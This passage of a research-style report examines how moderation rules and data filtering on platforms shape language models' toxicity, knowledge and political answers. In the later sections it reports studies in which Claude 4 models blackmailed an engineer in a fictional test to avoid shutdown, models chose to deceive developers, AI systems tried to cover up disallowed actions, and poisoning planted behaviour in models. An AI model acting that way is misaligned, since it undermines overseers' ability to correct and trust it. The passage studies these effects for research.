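| By content | Clickbait, conspiracy theories, boasting and similar material, as judged by GPT-4o mini | Posts that GPT-4o mini judged to be of high quality |

Each model trained three times over on 1.22 million tokens of posts, then on 5,000 examples of instructions and answers. For one model, Llama 3 8B, the researchers also mixed junk and comparison posts in different proportions. These are its results under the engagement definition:

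| Posts used | Science questions, with step-by-step reasoning | Finding information in long texts | Risk score for harmful requests (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| No junk | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| 20% junk | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
| 50% junk | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| 80% junk | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| All junk | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

The damage was large when the model was trained only on junk, and most wrong answers to the science questions involved skipped steps. The damage was also hard to undo. After further training on 50,000 examples of instructions and answers, the model still scored 17.3 points below the original on those questions.

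But these results provide little evidence about moderation. Xing and colleagues did not select posts for toxicity, and their engagement definition counts a short popular joke as junk. The comparison posts are also unusual, since only about 1 percent of posts exceed 100 tokens. The experiment therefore compares two extremes, neither of which resembles X as a whole.

Much of the effect on safety came from post length. When the researchers selected posts by length alone, junk raised the risk score by 28.6 points more than the comparison posts did. When they selected by popularity alone, the difference was 6.4 points. Popularity mattered more for reasoning, with a drop of 16.6 points compared with 10.0 for length. A model that has just trained on thousands of one-line posts may have learned to answer briefly, but the lasting damage suggests this isn't the only problem.

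Training on the comparison posts also made the model less safe. Under the content definition, the risk score rose from 61.4 to 83.8 after training on high-quality posts alone, and to 84.4 after training on junk. Nearly all of the increase came from the extra training, regardless of the quality of the posts.

A corpus builder could also exclude most of this junk without knowing a platform's rules. For example, Dolma's minimum length for Reddit comments would exclude almost all posts under 30 tokens.

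### What filters remove along with abuse

A looser rule can also affect a model through the builder's response to it. If more abuse appears on a platform, a toxicity filter removes more text, and some of what it removes is harmless. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on five samples of web pages, each with about 128,000 mentions of people who have an entry in Wikidata, a public database. They grouped the people by gender and by whether their origins were Western or "post-colonial", a category that includes African Americans. Four of the filters removed these shares of mentions:

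| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of offensive words used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase, a list of hate terms | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Dolma's hate classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Perspective, above 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |

The C4 word list and Dolma's classifier removed more mentions of women than of men, but Perspective affected the two groups almost equally. Part of the gap comes from pornography, since pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed. HateBase produced a different kind of error. Its most frequent matches included "married to" and "slave", and filtering out "slave" would remove a great deal of history from a corpus.

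The choice of filter also affects how much harmless text a builder loses for a given drop in toxicity. In the experiments by Longpre and colleagues, the C4 word list removed 21.4 percent of the corpus and lowered toxic output by 25.6 percent. Perspective with a cut-off of 0.7 removed only 14.2 percent of the corpus and lowered toxic output by nearly as much, 23.8 percent.

Stranisci and Hardmeier counted text about well-known people rather than text by members of minorities, and they trained no models. Longpre and colleagues cite earlier research that addresses some of these gaps. Jesse Dodge and others found little English from American minority communities in C4 after filtering. Two studies from 2021, by Xu and others and by Welbl and others, found that methods for making models less toxic, including data filters, can make them worse at predicting text from underrepresented groups. Perspective's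 higher toxicity scores for African American English, described earlier, would contribute to this problem.

A looser moderation rule could make this worse. If more insults appear in discussions about a minority, a filter that drops whole documents will also discard more of the ordinary conversation around those insults. The resulting model might produce no more insults than before but have learned less about the group. None of these studies tested that possibility.

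### From experimental doses to a rule change

In the earlier example, doubling the toxic share of Reddit's text raised the toxic share of Dolma by 0.058 percentage points. The experiments here, like the earlier one with 4chan text, changed far more of the data:

| Experiment | Smallest change | Multiple of 0.058 points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues, the Pile | 0.9% removed | 16 | Toxic output fell 1.9% |
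| Longpre and colleagues, C4 | 2.3% removed | 40 | No change in toxic output |
| Trhlik and colleagues | 3.39% of sentences removed | 58 | Weaker stereotypes |
| Xing and colleagues | 20% junk instead of none | 345 | Almost no change |

The multiples are only a rough guide, because each row counts something different. Even Perspective's scores are not comparable across studies. Longpre and colleagues removed 24 percent of C4 at a cut-off of 0.5, while Gehman and colleagues found only 2 to 4 percent of documents above the same cut-off in GPT-2's training corpus and a public recreation of it.

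A rough extrapolation is still possible if the effect is proportional to the amount of toxic text added or removed. At the cut-off of 0.9, toxic output on C4 fell by about 1.8 percent for each percentage point of text removed. At that rate, a change of 0.058 points would alter toxic output by 0.1 percent. Dropping the mildest documents had the steepest effect, raising toxic output by about 7.6 percent for each point added to the toxic share. At that rate, the same change would raise toxic output by 0.4 percent, taking the share of harmless prompts that produce it from 41.8 to 42.0 percent. Detecting that difference would take more than half a million prompts per model, and chance differences between training runs would probably be larger.

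The effect of toxic text may not be proportional to its share of the data, however. Xing and colleagues cite work by Yiming Zhang and others, who planted unwanted behaviour in models by manipulating only 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, less than twice the share in the Reddit example. But those researchers designed their text to teach a specific behaviour, whereas thousands of users posting different insults are not all teaching a model the same thing. Such attacks show that a tiny share of a corpus can matter, but they are a poor guide to the effect of ordinary abuse.

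A more realistic worry is that toxic text could be concentrated on one subject. The Reddit example added about 1.8 billion toxic tokens to Dolma. Suppose a tenth of them concerned a subject that makes up 0.1 percent of the corpus, or about 3 billion tokens. If those tokens replaced other text on that subject, its toxic share would rise by about 6 percentage points, a hundred times the rise for the corpus as a whole. Some changes no larger than that had measurable effects in these experiments. A rule that newly permits attacks on a small group could therefore change what a model writes about that group while barely changing its general toxicity score.

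To test this, researchers would need to add realistic posts in small amounts, train several models on each version of the corpus, and ask them about the affected subjects. All the posts would have to come from the same period, because Longpre and colleagues found that the age of a corpus affects a model's performance even after further training. Comparing models trained on posts from before and after a rule change would therefore mix the effect of the rule with the effect of the corpus's age. Researchers could start with the two versions of Dolma suggested earlier, with and without the banned forums.

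Using models as small as BabyLMs would make repeated runs practical, but a weak effect might not show up in them. When Longpre and colleagues varied the age of the text, each year between the corpus and the test lowered the scores of their 1.5-billion-parameter models by 0.41 points on average. The scores of their 20-million-parameter models fell by only 0.08 points.

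## How much of the effect survives post-training

The last premise is that a difference between two base models is still there once both have become assistants. To test it, researchers give both models the same post-training and measure the difference again. If $M_A$ and $M_B$ are the base models and $M'_A$ and $M'_B$ are the assistants made from them, the surviving share of the difference is

$$\rho=\frac{T(M'_B)-T(M'_A)}{T(M_B)-T(M_A)}.$$

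A value of 1 means the whole difference survives, and 0 means post-training erases it. A negative value means the model that behaved worse before post-training ends up better behaved. The experiments below give values from about 0.7 down to −1.4, so post-training can preserve most of a difference, or reverse it and make it larger.

The post-training uses two standard methods, supervised fine-tuning on example answers and direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the better answer more likely relative to the worse one.

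### More abuse in training, less in the answers

The negative values come from the 4chan experiment by Li and colleagues. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4, which they treated as clean, and added 4chan posts up to a stated 25 percent of the corpus, though their token counts imply a maximum nearer 22 percent. They kept the amount of C4 the same for every model and trained each mixture twice, from different random starting points.

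Each model then continued 3,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* and 3,000 from ToxiGen, a collection of harmless and hostile statements in which the hostile ones target 13 demographic groups. Perspective scored the results from 0 to 100. These are the ToxiGen scores that the paper gives as numbers:

| Share of 4chan text | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
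| 0% | 41.4 | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| 5% | | 38.4 | 33.9 |
| 10% | 49.5 | 37.6 | 27.5 |
| 15% | | 37.5 | 26.9 |
| 20% | | 38.2 | 29.3 |

Training on data with 10 percent 4chan text made the base model 8.1 points more toxic than the clean model. It was 1.7 points less toxic than the clean model after supervised fine-tuning and 11.4 points less toxic after DPO. $\rho$ is therefore about −0.2 for supervised fine-tuning and −1.4 for DPO.

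With only two training runs per mixture, the supervised result is too small to mean much. The DPO result is more convincing because it also appears on *RealToxicityPrompts*. The 4chan text raised the base model's toxicity score on that benchmark from 31.2 to 46.1, but after DPO the model scored 13.0, compared with 29.7 for the model trained on clean data. After DPO, toxicity was lowest with 15 percent 4chan text on ToxiGen and 10 percent on *RealToxicityPrompts*, and the benefit was smaller at 20 percent on both.

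A written instruction had a similar but weaker effect. When Li and colleagues told the models to be respectful and avoid stereotypes, the clean model's ToxiGen score fell to 32.1 and the 10 percent model's fell to 29.1.

DPO barely improved the clean model, so another model had a lot of room to do better. Commercial developers put far more work into post-training. If that work brings both models close to zero, neither can do much better than the other.

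### Why a common concept might be easier to suppress

Li and colleagues explain the reversal by the way models represent concepts. Inside a model, each token becomes a point in space, much like the tweet embeddings described earlier, and a concept such as toxicity may correspond to a direction in that space. A model with more concepts than dimensions has to let some of the directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. If $v_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, scaled to length 1, the concept's entanglement is

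$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|,$$

the largest absolute dot product with any other concept's direction.

In a two-dimensional space, if toxicity points along $(1,0)$ and medicine along $(0,1)$, the dot product is 0, and pushing the model away from toxicity does not move it along the medicine direction. If medicine points along $(0.6,0.8)$ instead, the dot product is 0.6, so every unit of movement away from toxicity also moves the model 0.6 units away from medicine. The formula uses the absolute value because directions that point opposite ways interfere just as much.

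The proposed explanation is that a concept the model rarely meets in training has to share its direction with others, while a common one gets a direction more of its own. Li and colleagues tested this in tiny networks with 4 dimensions and 12 "concepts", each a short artificial sequence. With so little room, the highest entanglement cannot fall below

$$\sqrt{\frac{12-4}{(12-1)\times 4}}\approx 0.43.$$

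Rare sequences were more entangled than common ones, and the gap closed as the researchers added more examples of them.

For the 1-billion-parameter models, the researchers tried to detect toxicity from the activity of each model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. They used a simple classifier on each head to separate toxic ToxiGen statements from harmless ones. Average accuracy was about 0.9 percentage points higher in the model with the most 4chan text in its training data than in the clean one, and more of its heads were especially accurate. The researchers did not measure entanglement in these models.

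This shows that toxicity had become slightly easier to detect, but not that it overlapped less with other concepts. A separate test of the overlap gave mixed results. The researchers steered the models away from toxicity by shifting the activity of 30 heads while the models wrote. If toxicity overlapped less with other concepts, steering should do less damage to the model's other abilities. Yet strong steering raised the prediction error on ordinary web text by 0.61 in the 10 percent model and by only 0.28 in the clean one. But even with weak steering, which raised its error by only 0.03, the 10 percent model scored lower on ToxiGen than the clean model did under strong steering.

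Superposition is in dispute. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the classic examples of it. In small versions of one image model, neurons covered broader categories instead of mixing unrelated ones. If the hypothesis is right, a model that has seen little abuse might confuse abuse with something related, such as slang or anger, and more examples could still help the model tell them apart. The 4chan result could therefore hold even if superposition is the wrong explanation for it.

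A simpler explanation is that 4chan posts have a recognisable style, so the model may have learned to treat them as a separate kind of writing that later training can turn off as a whole. This would matter for moderation, because abuse on Reddit or X is mixed in with ordinary conversation and might be harder to separate.

Labels could make the separation between toxic and non-toxic text explicit. Li and colleagues tested a method by Prabhumoye and others that adds a sentence before each training text saying whether it is toxic. When the prompt included the non-toxic label, the ToxiGen score was 19.0, compared with 41.4 for the ordinary clean model, though the RealToxicityPrompts score hardly changed. A platform that labels abusive posts instead of deleting them could in principle supply these labels, but only if the corpus builder copies them along with the posts.

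### Limits of the 4chan result

The 4chan models were small and were trained on less than a hundredth as much text as Dolma contains. Nobody knows whether the reversal also happens with the much smaller differences in training data that a rule change would produce.

The amount of C4 stayed constant, so the 10 percent model trained on about 2 billion more tokens than the clean one. Moderate doses of 4chan text also improved scores on a general knowledge test, so some of the benefit may come from more text or more varied text. A third model with 2 billion extra tokens of harmless forum posts would help test this.

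All the scores came from Perspective, which has the weaknesses described earlier. A model that learned to avoid the words that raise its toxicity ratings would get as good a score as one that had stopped insulting people, and a reply that changed the subject would get an even better one.

### Missing knowledge tends to stay missing

A moderation rule can remove information as well as change the tone, and later training has more trouble restoring missing information than changing tone. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first removed biology documents that might be relevant to weapons. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8 percent of the main pretraining data.

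On one test of the removed knowledge, the filtered models did no better than guessing, while their general knowledge hardly changed. Further training on Wikipedia articles did not bring the knowledge back. The same training quickly undid a safeguard that the researchers had added to an unfiltered model after pretraining, because the safeguard had only suppressed the knowledge.

These models had no instruction tuning, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen in a full assistant. The filtered models could answer questions correctly when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so live search could give an assistant facts that its training data lacked.

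Filtering worked for O'Brien and colleagues, but in the 4chan experiment leaving out bad text seemed to backfire. To explain the difference, they suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents, and works less well for tendencies such as rudeness, which need no particular facts. This explanation is speculative, but it fits both experiments.

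If it is right, a ban could leave a lasting gap in a model's knowledge of a community, such as its slang or disputes, even if post-training removed any effect on tone. The gap would probably be smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*, because that filter searched the whole corpus, while a platform can delete text only from its own site. News articles or other forums may contain the same information.

### Tendencies can survive too

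Some tendencies last longer than the 4chan result suggests. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size on different text about AI systems. They generated millions of documents in which an AI faces a choice, such as whether to deceive its developers, and made these about 1 percent of the training data. The AI behaves well in the documents given to one model and badly in those given to another. For a third model, the researchers filtered out most text about AI.

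They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of invented situations. On questions with matching documents in the training data, the base models chose the bad action this often:

| Training data | Bad action chosen |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% |
| Stories of AI behaving badly added | 51% |
| Stories of AI behaving well added | 9% |

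All four models then received the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by DPO on 270,000 pairs of answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the good examples chose the bad action 9 percent of the time, and the ordinary model chose it 34 percent of the time. The difference shrank from 36 to 25 percentage points, so $\rho$ is about 0.7.

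By contrast, the model trained on the bad examples started 6 points worse than the ordinary one but ended up better than it after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation as for 4chan, that early exposure to bad behaviour makes the behaviour easier to correct in later training.

When the researchers added bad examples only near the end of base-model training, the increases in bad behaviour did last through post-training. The latest version used about 500 million tokens of such text, roughly a tenth as much as in the main experiment. A developer who adds a platform's newest posts at the end of training could therefore get a different effect from one who mixes the same posts in throughout.

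Posts may do more lasting harm when a finished assistant is trained on them. Xing and colleagues could not fully repair the damage with instruction data, and the damage extended to safety. After the repair, the assistant's risk score for harmful requests was still 17.4 points worse than before it was trained on posts from X, although the repair data had 4.8 times as many tokens as the posts. Clean web text helped less than instructions did. However, the repair data were general instructions, so this doesn't show how well a full round of safety training would have worked.

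The evidence from Tice and colleagues also has limits. They trained only one model for each version of the data, and multiple-choice answers may not match what a model would do. They wrote thousands of documents for each tested situation, so the added text was much more focused than a platform's posts would be. On questions without matching documents, the bad examples made no difference to the base model, while the good ones lowered bad choices from 40 to 6 percent. Polite text might similarly have a broader effect than abuse, as Longpre and colleagues' experiment with removing the mildest documents suggested.

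### Where later training does not reach

Post-training can correct only what its examples cover in some way. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of conversations, but the test had them act on their own and use software tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that in unfamiliar situations like this, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

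Three of their results support this. In one such test, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the story had a different name, as if its safety training applied mainly to a character called Claude. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories of admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit of the documents also lasted through reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good answers.

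Correcting behaviour one situation at a time worked less well. When the researchers trained Claude on about 10,000 examples of refusing to misbehave in situations like the tests, the rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. Examples that also explained the reasons for refusing lowered it to about 3 percent. A much smaller set, in which Claude advised users on their own ethical problems, lowered it by about as much and gave the best overall result in a broader audit of Claude's behaviour.

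These experiments were about sabotage and blackmail, so applying their results to abuse takes some guesswork. Ordinary rudeness is among the behaviors that developers are most likely to cover in post-training. For instance, the safety examples that Tice and colleagues took from an open model's post-training dealt largely with toxicity and dangerous requests, and did little to reduce the deception in their tests. A platform's influence is more likely to last in areas that such examples don't cover, perhaps fiction, less common languages or politely worded stereotypes.

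Developers can't yet reliably predict where those places are. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic increasingly needs tools to anticipate how its training will shape a model's alignment. Lindsey also describes a growing need to investigate what caused unwanted behaviour, including attempts by AI systems to cover up disallowed actions.

### The likely effect of a looser rule

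These results give a rough estimate for the earlier Reddit example, in which a looser rule raised the toxic share of Dolma by 0.058 percentage points. In the 4chan experiment, adding 10 percentage points of toxic text raised the base model's ToxiGen score by 8.1, or 0.81 per percentage point. If the effect is proportional, the rule change would raise the base model's score by about 0.05 on the scale of 0 to 100. Multiplying by $\rho$ gives the effect on the finished model.

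The last column applies the same calculation to the earlier example of a single subject, on which the toxic share rose by 6 points:

| If post-training acts as in | $\rho$ | Change in overall score | Change on one subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 4chan experiment, DPO | −1.4 | −0.07 | −6.8 |
| The 4chan experiment, supervised fine-tuning | −0.2 | −0.01 | −1.0 |
| The experiment with good examples of AI behaviour | 0.7 | +0.03 | +3.4 |

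The last row takes its value of $\rho$ from a different behaviour, and the single-subject column assumes that one subject responds as toxicity in general does. The figures are therefore only a guide to the possible range.

Whether the effect on general toxicity is positive or negative hardly matters, because every estimate is less than a tenth of a point. That is far too small to detect with 3,000 prompts, and most users would never notice it. A looser moderation rule should leave a well-trained assistant about as polite as before, unless the developer adds the platform's text late in training or gives it much more weight than Dolma gave Reddit's.

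The effect could be noticeable for a group that the new rule permits people to attack, and it could make the model either less or more abusive towards that group. More abuse in the training data might help the model recognise such attacks and avoid them, as seems to have happened with DPO and 4chan data. But if the post-training examples rarely mention the group, the model may repeat what it learned from the posts. Researchers could test this by giving the same post-training to models trained with and without realistic posts about the group, and scoring ToxiGen's 13 groups separately instead of averaging them.

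## How control over published text shifts a model's political answers

Most of the experiments so far measured toxicity, but a moderation rule can also change which opinions appear on a platform, as Reddit's 2020 ban probably did. The best evidence that such changes reach a model comes from research on governments. Waight and colleagues traced text that the Chinese government scripts or selects, from an open training corpus to the answers of commercial chatbots. No platform controls text as tightly as the Chinese government does, so the results are better evidence that control over text can change a model's answers than that a moderation rule would do so.

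### Scripted text in an open corpus

The team started with two collections of what it calls state-coordinated media. One has 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research traced to scripts from central government bodies. The other has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of President Xi Jinping.

The researchers looked for this text in CulturaX, a public corpus of web pages with 189 million documents in Chinese. To compare two documents, they counted every run of five consecutive words in each. If run $g$ appears $a_g$ times in one document and $b_g$ times in the other, the similarity is

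$$\frac{\sum_g a_g b_g}{\sqrt{\sum_g a_g^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_g b_g^2}},$$

which is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no five-word run in common. A score of at least 0.2 counted as a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, and judged that 86 and 95 percent of them involved copying, either from each other or from a shared source.

About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, matched. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 percent, depending on the name. Documents about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate.

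Most of the matching pages shared a passage with a state article but also contained other material, rather than reprinting the article. These percentages count documents that include such text, so they overstate its share of the words. The other material may also explain why removing duplicates from CulturaX did not remove these pages.

Known government or Chinese news sites supplied 12.2 percent of the matches and 7.64 percent of all Chinese documents. The list of known sites was probably incomplete, but a developer who blocked every site on it would still have kept about 88 percent of the matches.

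Waight and colleagues point out that the matches outnumber documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia by 41 to 1. That comparison is uneven because the matches were identified by copied text and the Wikipedia documents by web address. When they searched for Wikipedia's text the same way they had searched for the state's, the ratio fell to about 12 to 1.

### Phrases that commercial models know by heart

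OpenAI and Anthropic don't let outsiders search their training data, so the team tested whether the companies' models could complete phrases from state media. It chose the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state text from the rest of CulturaX, and 1,000 that were most typical of the rest. The team gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and asked it to continue. It counted a phrase as memorised if changing fewer than 40 percent of the characters would turn the model's ending into the real one.

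Five models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for ordinary phrases. The state phrases should have been harder to guess, even if official language is formulaic, because only 6 percent of their openings had a single ending in CulturaX, compared with 44 percent of ordinary openings. The state openings were also much rarer in CulturaX, appearing a median of 89 times, compared with 3,469 for ordinary ones.

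The models' training data therefore probably included a good deal of this text. The test doesn't show where the text came from, because a slogan can enter the data through a blog or a foreign news report as well as a state newspaper.

The team later repeated this test and two of the others described below on the newest models available when the paper came out, and the main results held. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, reports that newer and larger models completed more of the phrases. The newer models include Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3.

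Some of that increase may come from changes in the method. The new scoring accepts the right ending anywhere in a model's answer instead of only at the start. The researchers rescored the older models the same way, but those models had been limited to 64 tokens. The newer ones could write 256, which gave them more chances to produce a match. The newer models were also told to continue the text without comment. Comparing state phrases with ordinary ones within the same model avoids these problems.

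### Training a model on scripted news

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They trained separate versions on three kinds of text:

- newspaper articles that followed a government script
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, similar in topic, year and length
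- Chinese web pages from CulturaX, similar in length and with almost no overlap with state-coordinated text

Every version then received the same 6,706 examples of instructions and answers, mostly in English. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China, asked in Chinese, with those of a Llama 2 model that had received only these examples.

All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable to the government. Scripted articles had the strongest effect, producing the figure mentioned earlier of almost 80 percent after 6,400 examples. General web pages in Chinese also raised the figure, so scripting accounts for only part of the increase. The unscripted articles are the best comparison because they also came from state-controlled newspapers. But the researchers matched articles only on broad topics such as business or local politics, so the scripted ones may have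 covered more flattering events.

The 80 percent figure also measures how often an answer was more favourable, not how much more favourable it was. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy. Their answers differed much less on whether local elections are fair, because the original model had already answered that they were "to a certain extent".

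The effect was strongest in Chinese and smaller in English. It carried over most to languages that share characters with Chinese, such as Japanese. The results were similar with a newer model, Llama 3.1.

Post-training weakened the effect when it used the same instruction examples translated into Chinese. The trained versions then differed less from the original. This fits the earlier evidence that post-training mainly corrects what its examples cover. If a developer does most of its post-training in English, the model's opinions in other languages might stay closer to what it learned in pretraining.

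The researchers warn that they don't know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training. They put the state text last in training, and to save computing power they trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

### The same question in two languages

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model on different data, but they can ask it the same question in Chinese and in English. If Chinese state media influence its answers, the ones in Chinese should be more favourable to China's government. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, both shown in the same language to hide which language the question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable in 75.3 percent of comparisons about China and 52.8 percent of comparisons about other subjects.

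The gap was larger in more capable models. With AI models as judges, the figure for questions about China was 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 percent for GPT-4o, and 68.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and 88.2 percent for its larger Claude Opus. The pattern also appeared with questions that real users had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

Even without any scripts, people might write more warmly about their own country in their own language. To test whether this explained the results, the team examined 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their national language. The models favoured a government more in the local language than in English mainly where press freedom was low. In the freest countries there was little difference, or the local-language answers were slightly more critical. Patriotism alone should have produced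 similar gaps in countries with and without a free press.

The trend did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so these languages don't produce more positive answers about every government. The trend held when they used Spanish instead of English as the comparison language, and for three of the four models when they used Chinese.

This is still a correlation, and press freedom also varies with wealth, region and many other factors. Developers may also put more post-training into some languages than others. Waight and colleagues argue that state influence on training data best explains the results of all six of their studies taken together. They also note that they could identify only some of the state-influenced text, and that nobody can observe a commercial model trained without such text.

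Control over the developer may matter much more than control over the web. DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company, was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99 percent of the team's questions, in both languages. The two models differ in both training data and post-training, so the comparison can't separate their effects. It is also hard to separate the causes of Grok's political answers, because X's owner also controls the model.

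### When text is missing

Scripting adds text, while most moderation removes it. The closest parallel is the comparison by Yang and Roberts of word embeddings from Baidu Baike and Chinese-language Wikipedia. For a word $t$, a set of positive words $P$ and a set of negative words $N$, they calculated

$$s(t)=\operatorname*{mean}_{p\in P}\cos(t,p)-\operatorname*{mean}_{n\in N}\cos(t,n).$$

A higher $s$ means the word appears in more positive contexts. For each concept, the effect size is the average $s$ of several words in Baidu minus their average in Wikipedia, divided by the standard deviation. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

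| Concept | Stability and prosperity against chaos and decline | General praise against general criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Collective action, such as protests | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| People the party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

The Baidu embeddings linked freedom and protest with chaos but not with criticism in general, so a test that used only ordinary positive and negative words would have missed this difference. The largest effects involve praise of the party itself, which deletion alone would produce only if it removed mostly criticism.

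In the last row, which is the most relevant to deletion, one measure shows dissidents in a worse light on Baidu Baike and the other shows the opposite. Yang and Roberts suggest that the encyclopedia contains too little about these people for the embeddings to place them reliably. Of the 18 dissidents they examined, 12 had more pages linking to them on Wikipedia than on Baidu Baike, although Baidu Baike is far larger. Baidu Baike had no entry for the activist Chen Guangcheng or for the June 4th Incident, the 1989 crackdown on the Tiananmen protests. When they tried to create an entry about another activist, Wu'erkaixi, the site returned an error.

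Removing posts about a subject may leave a model ignorant of it rather than hostile to it, as with the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. Tests of whether answers are favourable could miss this. Factual questions about the people and events in the removed posts would be a better test.

### Partisan text without the abuse

Toxicity filters won't necessarily remove a political slant. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text, three from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news outlets and three from left-leaning, non-political and right-leaning subreddits. The researchers first used a classifier to remove posts and articles that might be hateful.

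The researchers then gave the models the political compass test, a questionnaire with 62 statements that scores economic and social views from −10 to 10. RoBERTa can't write out answers, so they had it fill the gap in "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities it gave to words such as "agree" and "disagree". After RoBERTa was trained on left-leaning subreddits, its social score moved from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03, on the liberal side.

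Most of the other shifts were small. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news changed it by 0.64. News had a larger effect on the economic score, changing it by 0.90 points compared with 0.61 for Reddit. The Reddit average probably understates how far the models moved, because shifts to the left and right must partly cancel out. If all shifts counted as positive, a 6-point shift in one of the three Reddit versions would bring the average to at least 2.

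Training RoBERTa on more partisan text and for more passes did not push it to the political extremes. The earlier toxicity estimates assumed that effects grow in proportion to the amount of training, which may not hold for political effects.

The models also differed when used to detect hate speech. Feng and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa for this task, and those based on left- and right-leaning subreddits had similar overall accuracy, at 88.8 and 88.3 percent. But the left-leaning version scored 1.8 points higher at detecting hate against Black people, and the right-leaning one scored 1.7 points higher at detecting hate against white people. If a platform moderated with such a model trained on its older posts, the politics of those posts could slightly affect which new ones it removes.

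The team also split each collection at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Most models ended up further from the political centre after training on the later text. This resembles comparing one platform before and after a rule change, except that much else changed in American politics at the time.

None of these models was post-trained as an assistant. The political compass test is also crude, with vague statements and a focus on Western debates. The experiment is still useful evidence that ordinary political posts can shift a model's political answers, because the team had tried to remove the hateful ones.

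### State media in recent web data

Waight and colleagues examined one state's text in detail. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, from October 2026, covers many more states but uses a simpler method. The researchers searched FineWeb, a family of large open corpora, for the web addresses of state media outlets and collected 118 million articles in 114 languages. They count independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, along with outlets under government control.

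State media supplied 0.2 to 0.6 percent of English pages in each crawl, but 17.8 percent of those in Uyghur and 7.8 percent in Belarusian. They supplied 0.2 percent of Chinese pages, about an eighth of the share that Waight and colleagues found by matching text. The two methods define state media differently and use different corpora, but the gap is what one would expect if most official text reaches a corpus through other sites. The same problem could affect estimates of a platform's influence, since counting pages by web address misses posts copied to other sites.

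Controlled outlets' share of the English state media pages rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. The latest jump, which began in late 2024, happened mainly because independent broadcasters blocked crawlers. The researchers applied 2025 labels to every year. They now label the US government's international broadcasters as controlled. With 2022 labels, the share rose from 33 to 82 percent.

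The increase looks much smaller as a share of the whole corpus:

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State media | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets | 0.22% | 0.01% |

The last two rows, calculated here from the published percentages, show that controlled media grew only slightly while independent public broadcasters almost disappeared. Restrictions on crawling can therefore change the balance of opinion in a corpus even if no one publishes more propaganda. Something similar could happen if strictly moderated platforms blocked crawlers and loosely moderated ones didn't.

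State media can also affect answers through live search. The researchers gave four models articles from state media and asked them which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. Articles from a claimant country shifted the answers toward its claims, and articles in English had the strongest effect. A platform's rule change could affect answers through live search in the same way.

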